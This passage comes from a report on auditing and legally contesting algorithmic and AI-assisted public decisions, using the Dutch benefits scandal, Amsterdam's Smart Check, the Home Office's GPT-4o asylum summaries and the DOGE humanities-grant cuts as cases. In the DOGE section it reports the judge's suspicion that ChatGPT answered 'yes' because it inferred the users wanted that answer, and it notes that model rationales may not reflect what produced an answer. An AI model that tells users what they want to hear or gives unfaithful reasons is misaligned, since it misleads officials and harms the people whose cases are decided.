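Random flips hide the systematic ones, so the test needs more pairs. Running each version several times and taking the majority result removes some of the random flips. Testing 50 factors also takes more pairs, because each factor has to meet a threshold 50 times stricter, which is another reason to decide early which factors matter most. If the office has only 300 suitable files, the test can reliably detect only shifts of about 6 points or more, and finding nothing would not rule out an effect like the one for religion.

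Comparing decisions that officials make with and without the system's output requires far more files, because the two groups contain different applicants. If officials refuse about 30 per cent of applications, detecting a difference of 3.7 percentage points in the refusal rate requires about 2,400 files in each group.

Mira has only her own file. If the office let her rerun it, she could learn what affected her score, but not whether the system treats a whole group slightly worse. That evidence has to come from an auditor or the authority itself.

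### Nationality in the Dutch childcare-benefits model

Some real audits did not need an experiment. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic machines* (2021) describes a model that the Dutch tax authority began using in 2013 to score childcare benefit applications by their risk of being inaccurate. Civil servants reviewed the applications the model flagged but did not learn why it had flagged them, according to Cofone's *Public Institutions Can’t Outsource Their Reasoning*.

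The Dutch data protection authority investigated after complaints from a daycare centre and a childminder agency. The daycare centre had noticed that parents who lost their benefits were almost all of foreign origin. In 2017 the regulator asked the tax authority whether it recorded second nationalities and used them to select risky cases. The tax authority denied it, as NL Times reported. The regulator reported in July 2020 that over 1.4 million people were still registered as dual nationals in May 2018, although the tax authority should have deleted those data in 2014 (NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020)). Because eligibility depended on lawful residence, the tax authority did not need nationality to select cases, and the regulator called its use unlawful and discriminatory. The regulator's chairman said the tax authority had misled investigators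 several times.

Accounts of the case often merge the model's use of Dutch citizenship with the authority's use of second nationalities, which Equinet describes as an additional problem. Amnesty found that the model contained the field "Dutch citizenship: yes/no" and that non-Dutch applicants received higher scores, according to DutchNews.nl (2021). On that description, a Dutch parent with a second passport would have counted as Dutch in that field. An auditor needs to know which system used which field, because removing one field would leave the other in place.

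Removing both might not have been enough either. The model also gave people with low incomes higher risk scores, and NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service* (2021) reports that the algorithm had picked out low income as a signal by itself. If families of foreign origin had lower incomes on average, the model would still have selected them more often.

The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights later analysed all applications from 2014 and 2018 and found that parents of foreign descent were on average up to twice as likely to be selected for checks or other enforcement, according to NL Times. This comparison shows how unequal the burden was, but it can't by itself separate the effect of nationality from that of income. It is much stronger evidence when combined with the nationality field in the model, which shows that nationality counted but not how much of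 the gap it caused.

The Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million, according to IAPP's *Dutch DPA fines tax authority 2.75M euros*. The tax authority said it had fully deleted the dual-nationality data by mid-2020, Pinsent Masons reports. By then, it had wrongly accused more than 26,000 families, according to Cofone. The audits can't show how many of those accusations the model caused, because it only selected files and officials handled the rest of the process. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission urged the government to halt data-driven fraud profiling (NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026)).

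### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to avoid these mistakes with Smart Check, which selected welfare applications for investigation. Its 15 features excluded gender, ethnicity and other protected characteristics, and the city chose a type of model that people can read. Journalists examined Smart Check in Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' data, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for each group.

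The model had no field for nationality, so a paired test that changed only an applicant's nationality would have found no effect on the score. But other features can be correlated with nationality, so the journalists compared how often the model wrongly flagged people in different groups. They counted a flag as wrong if a human investigator saw no reason to investigate. The figures below are calculated from the published percentages for the original model.

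| Out of 1,000 applicants in each group | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 346 | 530 |
| Wrongly flagged | 137 | 177 |
| Share of flagged people who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Share of people with nothing to investigate who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |

In three of the four rows, the model appears harder on non-Dutch applicants, but a flag was more likely to be wrong if the applicant was Dutch. Both are true because investigators considered a larger share of non-Dutch applicants worth investigating (about 60 per cent, against 47 per cent of Dutch applicants). When those shares differ, an imperfect model generally can't equalise all these rates at once. The city chose to equalise the second row, so that each group would bear the same burden of needless investigations. That choice is defensible, but the measure depends on the investigators' judgement, which the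 city admitted was open to interpretation.

The city first ran the model on applications from 2021 and 2022 and had experts recheck the flagged ones, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. The city then gave past cases different weights and retrained the model, and most of this gap disappeared.

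In a live pilot from June to August 2023, the bias returned in the opposite direction. The model wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22 per cent more often than men. It also led to more investigations but was not noticeably better at finding applications that needed one. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the pilot.

It is unclear why the bias reversed. The model may have learned from unrepresentative cases, since more than half the applications in its training data were labelled worth investigating, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7 per cent of applicants. Without a margin of error, it is also hard to tell how much of the reversal was due to chance. The model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city could no longer compare the two. Leaving a random share of applications to caseworkers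 would have allowed that comparison.

The journalists had to trust the totals they received. They saw no sign of manipulation, but there is reason for caution because the city could not exactly reproduce some of its own earlier results. The pilot is still a good argument for testing systems in use. The city had consulted academics and a council of welfare recipients, and the Dutch government's algorithm register listed the bias analysis among the pilot's advantages, but neither the consultations nor the analysis predicted what would happen with new applicants.

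### A language model in British asylum decisions

No one appears to have published an independent audit of the reasoning of a language model that a court or public authority uses. The closest case is Britain's interior ministry, the Home Office, which uses one tool to summarise asylum interviews and another to search its policies on applicants' home countries. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* says both tools run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and that all asylum caseworkers have had the summary tool since April 2026.

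The Home Office evaluated the tools itself before the rollout. Its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) reports that specialists checked every summary before caseworkers saw it and removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or incomplete. Reviewers then sampled decisions made with and without the tool and found a similar share acceptable in both groups. A Cabinet Office evaluation team had reviewed and agreed the methods, according to a written answer to Parliament (Norris, *Asylum*, 2026).

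This evidence is limited because caseworkers in the pilot saw only summaries that had passed inspection, so the pilot could not show what happens when a bad summary reaches someone who is deciding a claim. The pilot was also small. Caseworkers logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without it. If about half of asylum claims succeed, samples of that size can reliably detect only a difference of at least about 16 percentage points in the success rate. According to the evaluation, the numbers were too small to test fully for different effects on different groups.

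Critics also overstate some of the findings. *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026) states that 23 per cent of caseworkers lacked full confidence in the summaries, but that figure represents six of 26 survey respondents.

Specialists have checked 203 AI summaries of asylum interviews since the Home Office rollout. Illingworth (2026) reports in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 139 passed and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. If the specialists chose the summaries at random, the failure rate is about 22 per cent, with a plausible range of 17 to 28 per cent. In a second review of 56 summaries that had failed or been flagged, 30 failed. If only those 30 count as failures, the rate falls to about 15 per cent, still above the 9 per cent in the pilot.

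Open Rights Group objects that the Home Office checked only 0.3 per cent of the summaries. That share hardly affects the precision of the estimated error rate, which depends on the number checked, and 203 is enough for a rough figure. The share matters more for the people affected. Illingworth estimates that the tool produced roughly 70,000 summaries in four months. If 22 per cent of them would fail the same check, about 15,000 inadequate summaries reached caseworkers without a specialist seeing them.

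Another problem is that a summary can leave out important facts without counting as a failure. It fails only if it is not useful for getting oriented in the case or scores badly for factual consistency. Specialists also score whether it omits important facts, but a low score for this does not make it fail. A summary that leaves out the applicant's main reason for fleeing might still fail as not useful, but one that leaves out a single supporting detail could pass, even though that detail might decide whether the caseworker believes her.

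The Home Office defends the tools by saying that trained caseworkers make every decision and use them only to navigate the records. But Alsherif and Deen say that caseworkers don't have to check a summary against the transcript. In the pilot, caseworkers with the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, and Illingworth argues that they save time only to the extent that they read the summary instead of the transcript. That is a little too strong, since some caseworkers used the summary to refresh their memory of a transcript they may already have read. Records of how long each caseworker had the transcript open would help to show how often the summary replaced it.

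None of these checks tests whether a defective summary leads to a different decision than an accurate summary of the same claim, or whether summaries vary with an applicant's religion or nationality. The Home Office has promised updated evaluations, and the borders inspectorate is considering whether to investigate the tools, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

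### How much access the auditor gets

What an auditor can find depends heavily on what she can examine.

| Access | What it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Comparing results between groups, and letters with drafts | Which factor caused a difference |
| Running queries | Changing factors and removing cited reasons | Factors she doesn't think to try |
| Internals and training data | Reading the fields of a scoring model and the past cases it learned from | How officials use the output |

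The Dutch human rights institute examined outcomes, while Arcuschin and colleagues needed only to run queries. The journalists who investigated a welfare risk score in Rotterdam had the most access. *rotterdam risk score* describes how they used freedom of information laws to obtain the code, the training data and the model. They found that the model appeared to discriminate by gender and language skill.

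Full access helps an auditor less with a language model than with a risk model. An auditor can check a risk model for a field called "citizenship", but GPT-4o has no such fields, and a government customer is unlikely to have its training data. Auditors would learn more from being allowed to run queries with the authority's real prompt. The Home Office has refused to publish its prompt, so Illingworth rebuilt one and ran it a hundred times. A test like this can show how much such a tool's output varies, but the real tool may not make the same errors.

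### Who should do it

The agency is best placed to run most of these tests because it has the files, can run the system with its real settings, and can tell officials to decide without the output. But it may prefer not to know the results. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Amsterdam tested its model and stopped using it when the results were bad.

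A supplier knows its model better than any customer and can test each new version before release. But it usually lacks the applicants' files, has no control over how officials work, and wants to keep the contract. Its general safety tests also don't cover the prompt an immigration office writes.

Regulators can demand documents and impose fines, but the Dutch case shows that they should check an agency's answers against the system. About three years passed between the Dutch regulator's question and its report. Outside researchers can choose questions that an agency would rather avoid and can publish what they find, but their access depends on cooperation or information requests. Five of the ten requests in the Home Office investigation failed on cost grounds, according to Illingworth. Researchers may also have a position to defend. Open Rights Group campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration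 decisions, so its figures are worth checking against the documents it obtained.

A court could give an expert it appoints access that an agency would refuse to a journalist, and both sides could question her methods. But her task is to answer the question in dispute, possibly years after the decision, when the supplier may have retired the model. A test on 810 pairs of files would also cost far more than most people could spend on a dispute over a single permit. Such a test would make more sense in a case brought by many applicants against the system as a whole.

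## What can a person who contests a decision obtain and prove?

Most people who contest a decision depend on the documents and answers that a court or regulator can obtain for them. An American lawsuit over cancelled research grants shows how much this evidence can reveal when officials have used a chatbot.

### The humanities grants

In early April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 grants, worth over $100 million, that the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), a federal agency, had awarded to scholars, writers and research institutions. Two men in their twenties, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, chose which grants to cancel. They worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body that President Trump had created that January. Neither had earlier experience of government or of reviewing humanities projects.

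Three scholarly associations, the Authors Guild and seven grant holders sued. Colleen McMahon, a federal judge in New York, ruled for them in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026) and reconstructed how the two men had worked.

The President had ordered agencies to stop funding several subjects, including diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). NEH staff rated their recent grants high, medium or low for their connection to these subjects, or marked them "N/A". Fox then looked for reasons to cancel the N/A grants as well. He gave ChatGPT each grant's short description with the same prompt, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He told it to answer yes or no with an explanation, in under 120 characters. He did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

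ChatGPT classed all of these projects as DEI:

| Project | From ChatGPT's explanation |
|---|---|
| A history of how the plastics industry influenced city building and waste codes | A one-sentence summary of the project, followed by "#DEI" |
| Digitising flap books from a medical library | "promoting inclusivity in digitization efforts" |
| Recovering ancient writings attributed to Moses | Insight into "Jewish thought" |
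| An anthology of fiction about the Holocaust by Soviet Jewish writers | "themes of witnessing, memory, and resilience" |
| Digitising African-American newspapers from California | "preserving and sharing underrepresented voices" |

The termination letters did not tell the grant holders any of this. One version said that the grant no longer served the agency's needs and priorities, that it materially failed to comply with its terms, and that the NEH was redirecting its money to further the President's agenda. It cited an executive order on shrinking the federal bureaucracy and did not mention DEI or ChatGPT. Nobody had checked whether individual grant holders had broken their terms.

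DOGE staff drafted the letters, typed the signature of Michael McDonald, the NEH's acting chairman, and sent them from outside the agency's email system. McDonald did not know that anyone had used ChatGPT. The stated reasons therefore matched neither the model's rationales nor McDonald's own thinking.

### What the plaintiffs found out

In American civil cases, each side can usually demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath during a stage called discovery. But when someone challenges an agency decision, the court normally reviews only the administrative record, which the agency itself puts together.

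Here the government produced 27 documents. They did not show how the grants were selected, who had applied the criteria or that AI was involved. In December 2025 McMahon ruled that this could not be the whole record, ordered the government to complete it and allowed discovery. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. She concluded that it had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not searched for the rest in good faith.

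The new evidence included the spreadsheets with the prompt and ChatGPT's answers, and an email of 1 April 2025 in which McDonald asked Fox to spare any grant whose "DEI rationale" showed no connection with DEI. McDonald added that the decision was DOGE's either way. Cavanaugh testified that he and Fox had rejected this request. He also said that they had read only the descriptions in the spreadsheet, never the grant applications, and that Fox had cited "pressure from the top" only as a tactic to hurry McDonald.

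McMahon's two main rulings show how much this evidence mattered. In 2025, before discovery, she thought the plaintiffs were likely to win their free speech claim but had not shown they were likely to win their claim that DOGE acted without legal authority. In 2026 they won both, along with a discrimination claim they had added since the first ruling.

The claim about DOGE's powers depended most on the hidden documents. Congress gave the NEH's chairperson the power to make its grants, and the President's own orders gave DOGE only an advisory role. The government said McDonald had made the final decision, and he testified that he had. McMahon called his signature a "fig leaf" and rejected this account because of his email and because he could not explain why some grants had survived and others had not.

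On free speech, she accepted that a government may choose its own message. But NEH grants pay for scholars' own work, and officials may not withdraw them because they dislike the views in that work. She treated DEI as a viewpoint and the prompt as a filter for finding people who held it.

The discrimination claim rested on the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection. According to ABC News' *Judge says DOGE grant terminations are unlawful and 'troubling'* (2026), McMahon found that DOGE had "blatantly used" race, gender and other protected characteristics. *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (Ascher, 2026) gives one of the clearest examples, in which ChatGPT flagged a book on the ground that it "explores a Black-led project".

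McMahon did not rule on the claim that the terminations were arbitrary, which is the usual way to challenge a badly reasoned decision in American law. Recent Supreme Court orders had cast doubt on whether her court could hear that claim in a dispute over grant money, and the plaintiffs were winning on other claims. Her ruling therefore does not establish that an agency breaks the law merely by relying on ChatGPT or giving poor reasons.

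Even a complete win did not produce immediate payment. On 7 May 2026, McMahon permanently barred the government from giving effect to the terminations, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The government must withdraw the letters but need not pay the grants immediately, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Judge rules DOGE’s cuts to humanities grants were unconstitutional*. McMahon had explained in 2025 that only the Court of Federal Claims could order payment (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald*). The government appealed on 6 July 2026 but must comply in the meantime, according to ACLS, the lead plaintiff. The appeal court does not appear to have ruled yet.

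### Blaming ChatGPT

The government also argued that any sorting by viewpoint was ChatGPT's doing, so there was no constitutional problem. The Spokesman-Review reports that McMahon compared this argument to a comedian's catchphrase, "The devil made me do it". She called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" in a passage quoted in WTOP News' *Judge rules Trump administration’s cancellation of humanities grants was unconstitutional* (2026). DOGE chose the tool, wrote the prompt, set the criterion and then adopted the answers as its own grounds.

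This reasoning is most convincing for the prompt, which Fox wrote himself. It is less obvious for a particular answer, since nobody at DOGE had ever thought that flap books promote DEI. But this is no defence for the government. An official who penalises someone for an opinion can violate the First Amendment even if the person never held it, under *Heffernan v. City of Paterson* (2016), the Supreme Court precedent McMahon cited. If DOGE cancelled a grant because it believed a wrong answer, it still cancelled the grant for the viewpoint it thought the grant promoted.

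It is less clear how many grants were terminated because of ChatGPT's answers. The final list combined those answers with the NEH staff's ratings and DOGE's own choices, so Ascher goes too far in writing that DOGE adopted the outputs wholesale as the basis for terminating more than 1,400 grants. DOGE put about 1,477 grants on its lists and spared only about 40 from the Biden years, and McDonald's email implies that some of the grants listed for termination had rationales showing no link to DEI.

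If DOGE usually cut a grant even when ChatGPT answered "no", the answer seldom affected the decision. An auditor could check this by comparing the shares of "yes" and "no" grants that survived. A small difference would mean the chatbot had mostly supplied justifications for cuts DOGE would have made anyway. Even then, the prompt would be good evidence of what DOGE was looking for.

### Questioning officials about their thinking

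American courts rarely let anyone ask officials how they reached a decision. The leading case is *United States v. Morgan* (1941). The Secretary of Agriculture had set the maximum fees that agents at the Kansas City stockyards could charge for selling livestock. The agents got permission to question him under oath, and their lawyers asked at length how he had studied the evidence and whom he had consulted. The Supreme Court held that he should never have been questioned this way, reasoning that judges can't be questioned like this about their judgments and that officials who decide such cases deserve the same protection.

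An official's protection from questioning is a presumption, and the US Supreme Court set out its limits in *Citizens to Preserve Overton Park v. Volpe* (1971), a case about a motorway through a park in Memphis. A challenger needs strong evidence of bad faith or improper behaviour to question an official who made findings at the time of the decision. If there are no such findings, questioning the official may be the only way for a court to review the decision.

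*Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019) is the best-known case in which a court rejected an official's stated reason as a pretext. Commerce Secretary Wilbur Ross had decided to add a citizenship question to the 2020 census, saying that the Justice Department needed the answers to enforce the Voting Rights Act. Internal documents showed that he had wanted the question since soon after taking office, and that his staff had looked for another department to request it. The Supreme Court concluded that the voting-rights reason appeared to be contrived and sent the decision back. It also said that a court may not reject a decision merely because the official had other, unstated reasons.

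Ross never had to testify, because the Supreme Court blocked his deposition. The plaintiffs proved the pretext with emails and other people's testimony. They also needed some luck, since the Court thought the trial judge had ordered discovery too early and excused this only because of evidence that emerged later.

McMahon relied on that case in explaining why the government had to complete its record. The grant holders were in a good position to ask for more because their letters were almost identical and the record contained no explanation, written at the time, of how DOGE had selected the grants.

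Someone in Mira's position would find it harder to get permission to examine how the decision was made, because her refusal letter discusses her own income and looks like the findings of an official who read her file. If DOGE had asked ChatGPT to write a tailored paragraph for each of the 1,400 letters, the grant holders would have had much less reason to suspect that nobody had read their applications. Software that makes it easy to draft individual reasons may therefore make such permission harder to get.

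### Why prompts are good evidence of motive

An official who has a language model review files must put the test it applies into words. If she reads the files herself, she never has to write the test down, and a year later she may have forgotten it or have an interest in remembering it differently. Fox wrote his prompt before anyone had sued, used it for every grant, and kept it in a spreadsheet beside the answers. Ascher calls this kind of smoking gun extremely rare in constitutional litigation.

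There were signs of motive besides the AI evidence. Before he met the agency's leaders, Fox had searched grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants" and "gay", and had sorted the results under "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants". A court could have inferred much about motive from those labels alone. The prompt mainly made it harder to claim that DOGE had applied a neutral test.

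ChatGPT's answers need more careful handling than the prompt. They don't reliably show what produced ChatGPT's conclusions, for the same reasons as any other model rationale. They are evidence of what an official believed only if the official adopted them. McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had inferred from the repeated requests that the users wanted to hear "yes" and had answered accordingly. That is plausible, but nobody tested it in the case. An expert could have run the same descriptions with a neutral prompt and counted how many answers changed.

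Other cases may produce less revealing prompts. After this ruling, a well-advised agency might ask the model whether each grant "fits current priorities" and avoid writing down what that phrase means. Agencies can also delete their prompts, or argue that the American legal privilege for internal deliberations protects the prompts from disclosure. And a prompt contains only the instructions to the language model, so Mira's would not show what had raised her score.

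### What the main routes give

People who cannot get American-style discovery have to use other rights. If Mira had all of these rights, each would give her something different.

| Route | What Mira might get | What she would probably not get |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery in an American lawsuit | The prompt, the draft, internal emails and testimony | An account of how the scoring model weighs addresses, unless the court orders a test |
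| Access under EU data-protection law | Her data and her score, and in some cases an explanation of how the system produced it | The official's legal analysis, other applicants' files |
| Article 86 of the EU's AI Act | The system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements | Logs, prompts and code |
| An American claim to a fair procedure | A ruling that the authority may not use a score nobody can check | The supplier's formula |

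A person can also make a freedom-of-information request if the law covers the body involved. In a separate case, the government told the US Supreme Court that DOGE was exempt because it only gave advice. McMahon later used those statements against the government, since a body that could only give advice could not lawfully have decided which grants to cancel.

### Data-protection access and *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*

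Under Article 15 of the GDPR, people can ask any organisation for a copy of the personal data it holds about them. This right doesn't depend on whether a human made the decision. Mira could use it to obtain her score and the list of addresses in her file, unless national law restricts access.

A person who contests a decision might not obtain the official's reasoning. In *YS and Others* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked for the internal notes in which case officers had analysed their applications. The EU's Court of Justice held that the facts about the applicants in the notes were personal data but that the legal analysis was not. That ruling predates the GDPR, and the Court has since read "personal data" more broadly in other settings, so a new applicant might obtain the analysis.

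If a decision is based solely on automated processing, Article 15 also gives the person a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court explained what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) on 27 February 2025. A mobile-phone company had refused someone known as CK a contract costing about €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. CK had already won a ruling in Austria that Dun & Bradstreet owed more information, but went back to court because the ruling proved hard to enforce.

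The Court held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the company had actually applied to CK's data. Neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would be enough, because most people could not understand them. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result.

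The word "actually" means that a company has not complied if it gives a sensible explanation unrelated to its calculation, so this right in effect requires a faithful explanation. The Court's suggestion about different data is also close to a counterfactual test. If the office told Mira that one address instead of four would have lowered her score from 78 to 52, she would know what the auditor found. But the office would choose which changes to mention, and methods for explaining a score can disagree without any being false.

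Mira would also have to show that the decision was based "solely" on automated processing, even though an official signed her letter. The SCHUFA ruling could help her only if she had evidence of how officials treat other people's scores, and she will not get that by requesting her own data.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 applies to decisions based on a high-risk system's output, even if a human took the final step. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person affected must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can then ask whoever used the system for a "clear and meaningful" explanation of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

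Article 86 would help Mira because it would oblige the office to tell her that a system had scored her application and drafted her letter. It does not clearly oblige the office to tell her which facts affected the score. "The system assessed your application and an official confirmed the result" describes the system's role, though a court might not find that explanation meaningful. The office would also write the explanation itself, and Article 86 gives Mira no right to the records she would need to check it. The right to an explanation does not apply where other EU law already provides it, or where the law makes an exception for the system.

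The start date of the right in Article 86 is uncertain. The Digital Omnibus postponed the chapter on high-risk systems, but Article 86 is in a later chapter on remedies, so someone could argue that the right has applied since August 2026. However, the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that define which systems are high-risk are in the postponed chapter. It is safer to assume that people like Mira cannot rely on the right before 2 December 2027.

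### Trade secrets

Suppliers often refuse to explain a score because competitors could copy the method. Courts have responded to this in quite different ways.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis challenged his six-year prison sentence. The judge had referred to his high risk scores from COMPAS, the commercial system that Rudin criticised. The supplier kept the weights secret, and Loomis argued that he could not contest a score without knowing how the system had calculated it. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his claim. It reasoned that he could check the answers and records used to calculate the score, and that a judge may use the score only as one consideration among others. It also required future reports to warn judges about the score's limits, including that the weights are secret.

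Checking the inputs protects people against clerical errors but not against a bad formula. Under the same rule, Mira could confirm that she had lived at four addresses. She would not learn that this had lowered her score by 26 points, and could not argue that it should not have affected her score.

A federal court in Texas sided with teachers on a similar question in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017). The school district used a secret statistical model to rate teachers on their pupils' test results, and used the ratings in deciding whom to dismiss. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores. The teachers' expert could not reproduce them either, despite having more access to the code than any teacher would get. Because the scores depended on one another, correcting an error in one could change all the others.

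The judge let the teachers go to trial on their claim that this denied them a fair procedure. He did not order the supplier to reveal its method, because he thought that when an agency bases such decisions on an algorithm too secret to check, the remedy is to overturn the policy and let the supplier keep its secret. The district later settled and agreed not to use the scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores could not be verified.

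The outcomes differ partly because the Houston scores could be the main ground for dismissal, whereas the Wisconsin court insisted that COMPAS was only one factor in the sentencing decision. A government defendant will therefore want to describe its score as background information, and the person contesting the decision will need evidence that the score played a larger part in it.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the two sides' interests and decides what the person may see. The Court of Justice rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access where it would reveal a trade secret. The regulator or reviewing court can then compare the explanation with the real method if it has someone who understands the method, but the person affected may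 still have to accept its word.

### A true reason that does not help

People also want reasons so that they can do better next time. Suppose the statute in Mira's case requires health insurance as well as a stable income, and her insurance has lapsed. Failing either requirement is enough for a refusal.

| What Mira puts right | Result if she applies again |
|---|---|
| Neither | Refused on both grounds |
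| Income only | Refused because she has no insurance |
| Insurance only | Refused because her income is unstable |
| Both | Approved |

The letter mentions only her income, which is a true reason. She works without a break for a year, pays the fee again and gets a second refusal, this time over insurance she could have bought at any point during that year.

The kind of information suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* could mislead her too. The office could truthfully tell her that neither a stable income alone nor insurance alone would have changed the result, and she might conclude that neither matters.

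The same problem arises in court. If Mira persuades a judge that the office misread "stable", the office can reconsider and refuse her again, this time for lack of insurance, much as the Commission in *Chenery* reached the same result for new reasons. A lawyer who knew about both grounds beforehand could have told her that winning on only one was not worth the cost.

The family with too many assets and a second ground against it is an example from Arunkumar's study of refusals under benefit and computer-access rules. Arunkumar also calculated how often correcting one ground would still leave an applicant refused. For the American public-housing rules, the study lists all 2,304 combinations of the relevant facts. The rules refuse 2,292 of them, and 2,204 of those refusals have at least two grounds. Correcting a single ground would not be enough in any of the 2,204. Real applicants probably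 have fewer problems at once than these hypothetical combinations, but an applicant with only two grounds against them would still be refused after correcting one.

Checking that an explanation is true does little to prevent this. When a refusal had several grounds, explanations that fully covered none of them gave the applicant a possible way to succeed 48 per cent of the time. The figure was 49 per cent for explanations that fully covered one ground and 75 per cent for those that covered two or more.

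Even these figures overstate how much the explanations help, because an explanation can cite the right facts without telling the applicant what to change. Arunkumar therefore also had thirteen models explain each refusal to the person who had made the request, and tested their advice exactly as written. The advice worked 8 to 56 per cent of the time, depending on the model, although 37 to 95 per cent of the explanations cited the right facts. Even when told to spell out what needed to change, three smaller models gave advice that worked only 17 to 21 per cent of the time.

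When the prompt included every ground found by the program that had made the decision, the same three models did much better, citing enough facts in about 95 per cent of cases. An agency with a rule-based system could do this at little cost, since its software can already work out the grounds. One model passed on every public-housing refusal when it had the rules, but on only 15 per cent when it had to explain the refusal without them. An official who pastes a decision into a chatbot and asks for a letter is, roughly, asking it to work without the rules.

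All the cases were artificial, and a language model identified the facts that each explanation cited. Arunkumar checked 200 explanations by hand and reached the same verdict on 95 per cent of them, so mistakes in reading the explanations probably don't account for the main results. The larger doubt is whether the results apply to a rule like Mira's, because nobody can list every way in which an official might find an income unstable, whereas a program can list every ground when the rule is a $100,000 limit.

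An authority may also have reasons not to disclose every ground for a decision. Arunkumar accepts that a full list can help an attacker probe a computer system's defences, but thinks benefits are different because people lose time and money when an explanation is incomplete. An immigration office could reply that a full list would also help people evade its fraud checks. That is a fair argument for keeping some risk indicators secret, but not for failing to tell an applicant that an insurance policy is missing.

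For some applicants, no list of changes would help. Under the three sets of benefit rules, between 45 and 86 per cent of the combinations refused on several grounds included facts that the applicant could not change and that were enough on their own for a refusal. The useful explanation in such a case is that applying again would be pointless, but Arunkumar did not measure whether the models would give it.

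## Is a sound reason enough if something else produced the decision?

The immigration office told Mira that it had refused her because she had no wages in March and April. The gap in wages was real, and an official could reasonably call such an income unstable, but the auditor found that her four addresses had pushed her score over the threshold. Judges and legal scholars disagree about whether a refusal like this should stand. Three cases help show how their four main answers differ.

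In the checked-draft case, a language model writes a correct refusal, and an official checks every fact against the file and every rule against the statute before signing it.

The nationality case concerns Leila, another invented applicant at Mira's office. She also had two months without wages, and her letter gives that gap as the reason for refusing her. When an auditor reruns her file many times, the system nearly always refuses her. It approves her if the auditor fills in the missing wages, or if the auditor leaves the gap and changes her nationality, which the statute does not allow the office to consider. The reason in her letter is therefore true, and the gap is an operative factor, but the letter leaves out her nationality, which is also one.

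The last case is Judge Wingate's restraining order in Mississippi, which contained false passages that he said made no difference.

### Reasons only have to justify

Olsen, Slosser and Hildebrandt (2020), in *What's in the Box*, start from Danish law and distinguish a legal explanation from a causal one. Their example is a parent who asks a municipality to compensate her for earnings lost while caring for a sick child. If the municipality refuses, it must explain why the illness does not count as "serious" under the statute, perhaps by comparing the symptoms with those on an official list. A complete description of the caseworker's brain activity could be accurate and still not tell the parent whether the municipality had read the statute correctly, and a list of a model's mathematical weights would be no more useful to her.

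Slosser (2022) concludes in *Thoughts on the Black Box* that AI-assisted decisions should meet the standard that already applies to people: "The human standard of reason giving, no more, no less." He adds that keeping this standard leaves the authority fully responsible for a decision, however it was produced.

To check that software meets the standard, they propose an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether a machine can pass for a person. A caseworker and a program each draft a decision on the same file. A senior official, who does not know which draft came from the program, chooses the more convincing one and uses it to finalise the decision. The program then learns from the final version.

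On this view the checked draft is plainly acceptable. The nationality case is harder. Leila's letter states a rule, a fact and the connection between them, and the senior official might well prefer it in a blind comparison. Choosing the more convincing draft cannot reveal a factor that neither draft mentions. But if the office kept both drafts from a thousand files, an auditor could check whether the program refused people of some nationalities more often than the caseworkers did. The pairs of drafts would be better evidence than the senior official's choices. A person would still have to draft every decision, so the test would save no drafting time, and an office would probably run it only on a sample.

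Olsen and colleagues want people to use existing legal remedies against discrimination. On their view, Leila could win under equality law even if her letter satisfied the duty to give reasons. But nothing in the letter would make her suspect she had a claim.

Leila's letter also conflicts with the principle that like cases should be treated alike, which Slosser gives as the reason caseworkers compare new files with old ones. The letter implies that the office treats a two-month gap as unstable income, but the office approved people of other nationalities who had the same gap, so it was following a different rule from the one it stated. According to Olsen and colleagues, Danish law requires an explanation to be truthful and to cover the whole decision. On a strict reading, Leila's fails both requirements.

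Slosser admits that the approach suits only routine decisions made on paper, where past cases are a good guide. He also accepts that people may distrust a standard letter from a machine even if they would accept the same words from a person. His most serious caveat is that the reasons authorities give now may be too thin, in which case holding AI to the same standard could make the problem permanent.

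### Reasons must be the operative ones

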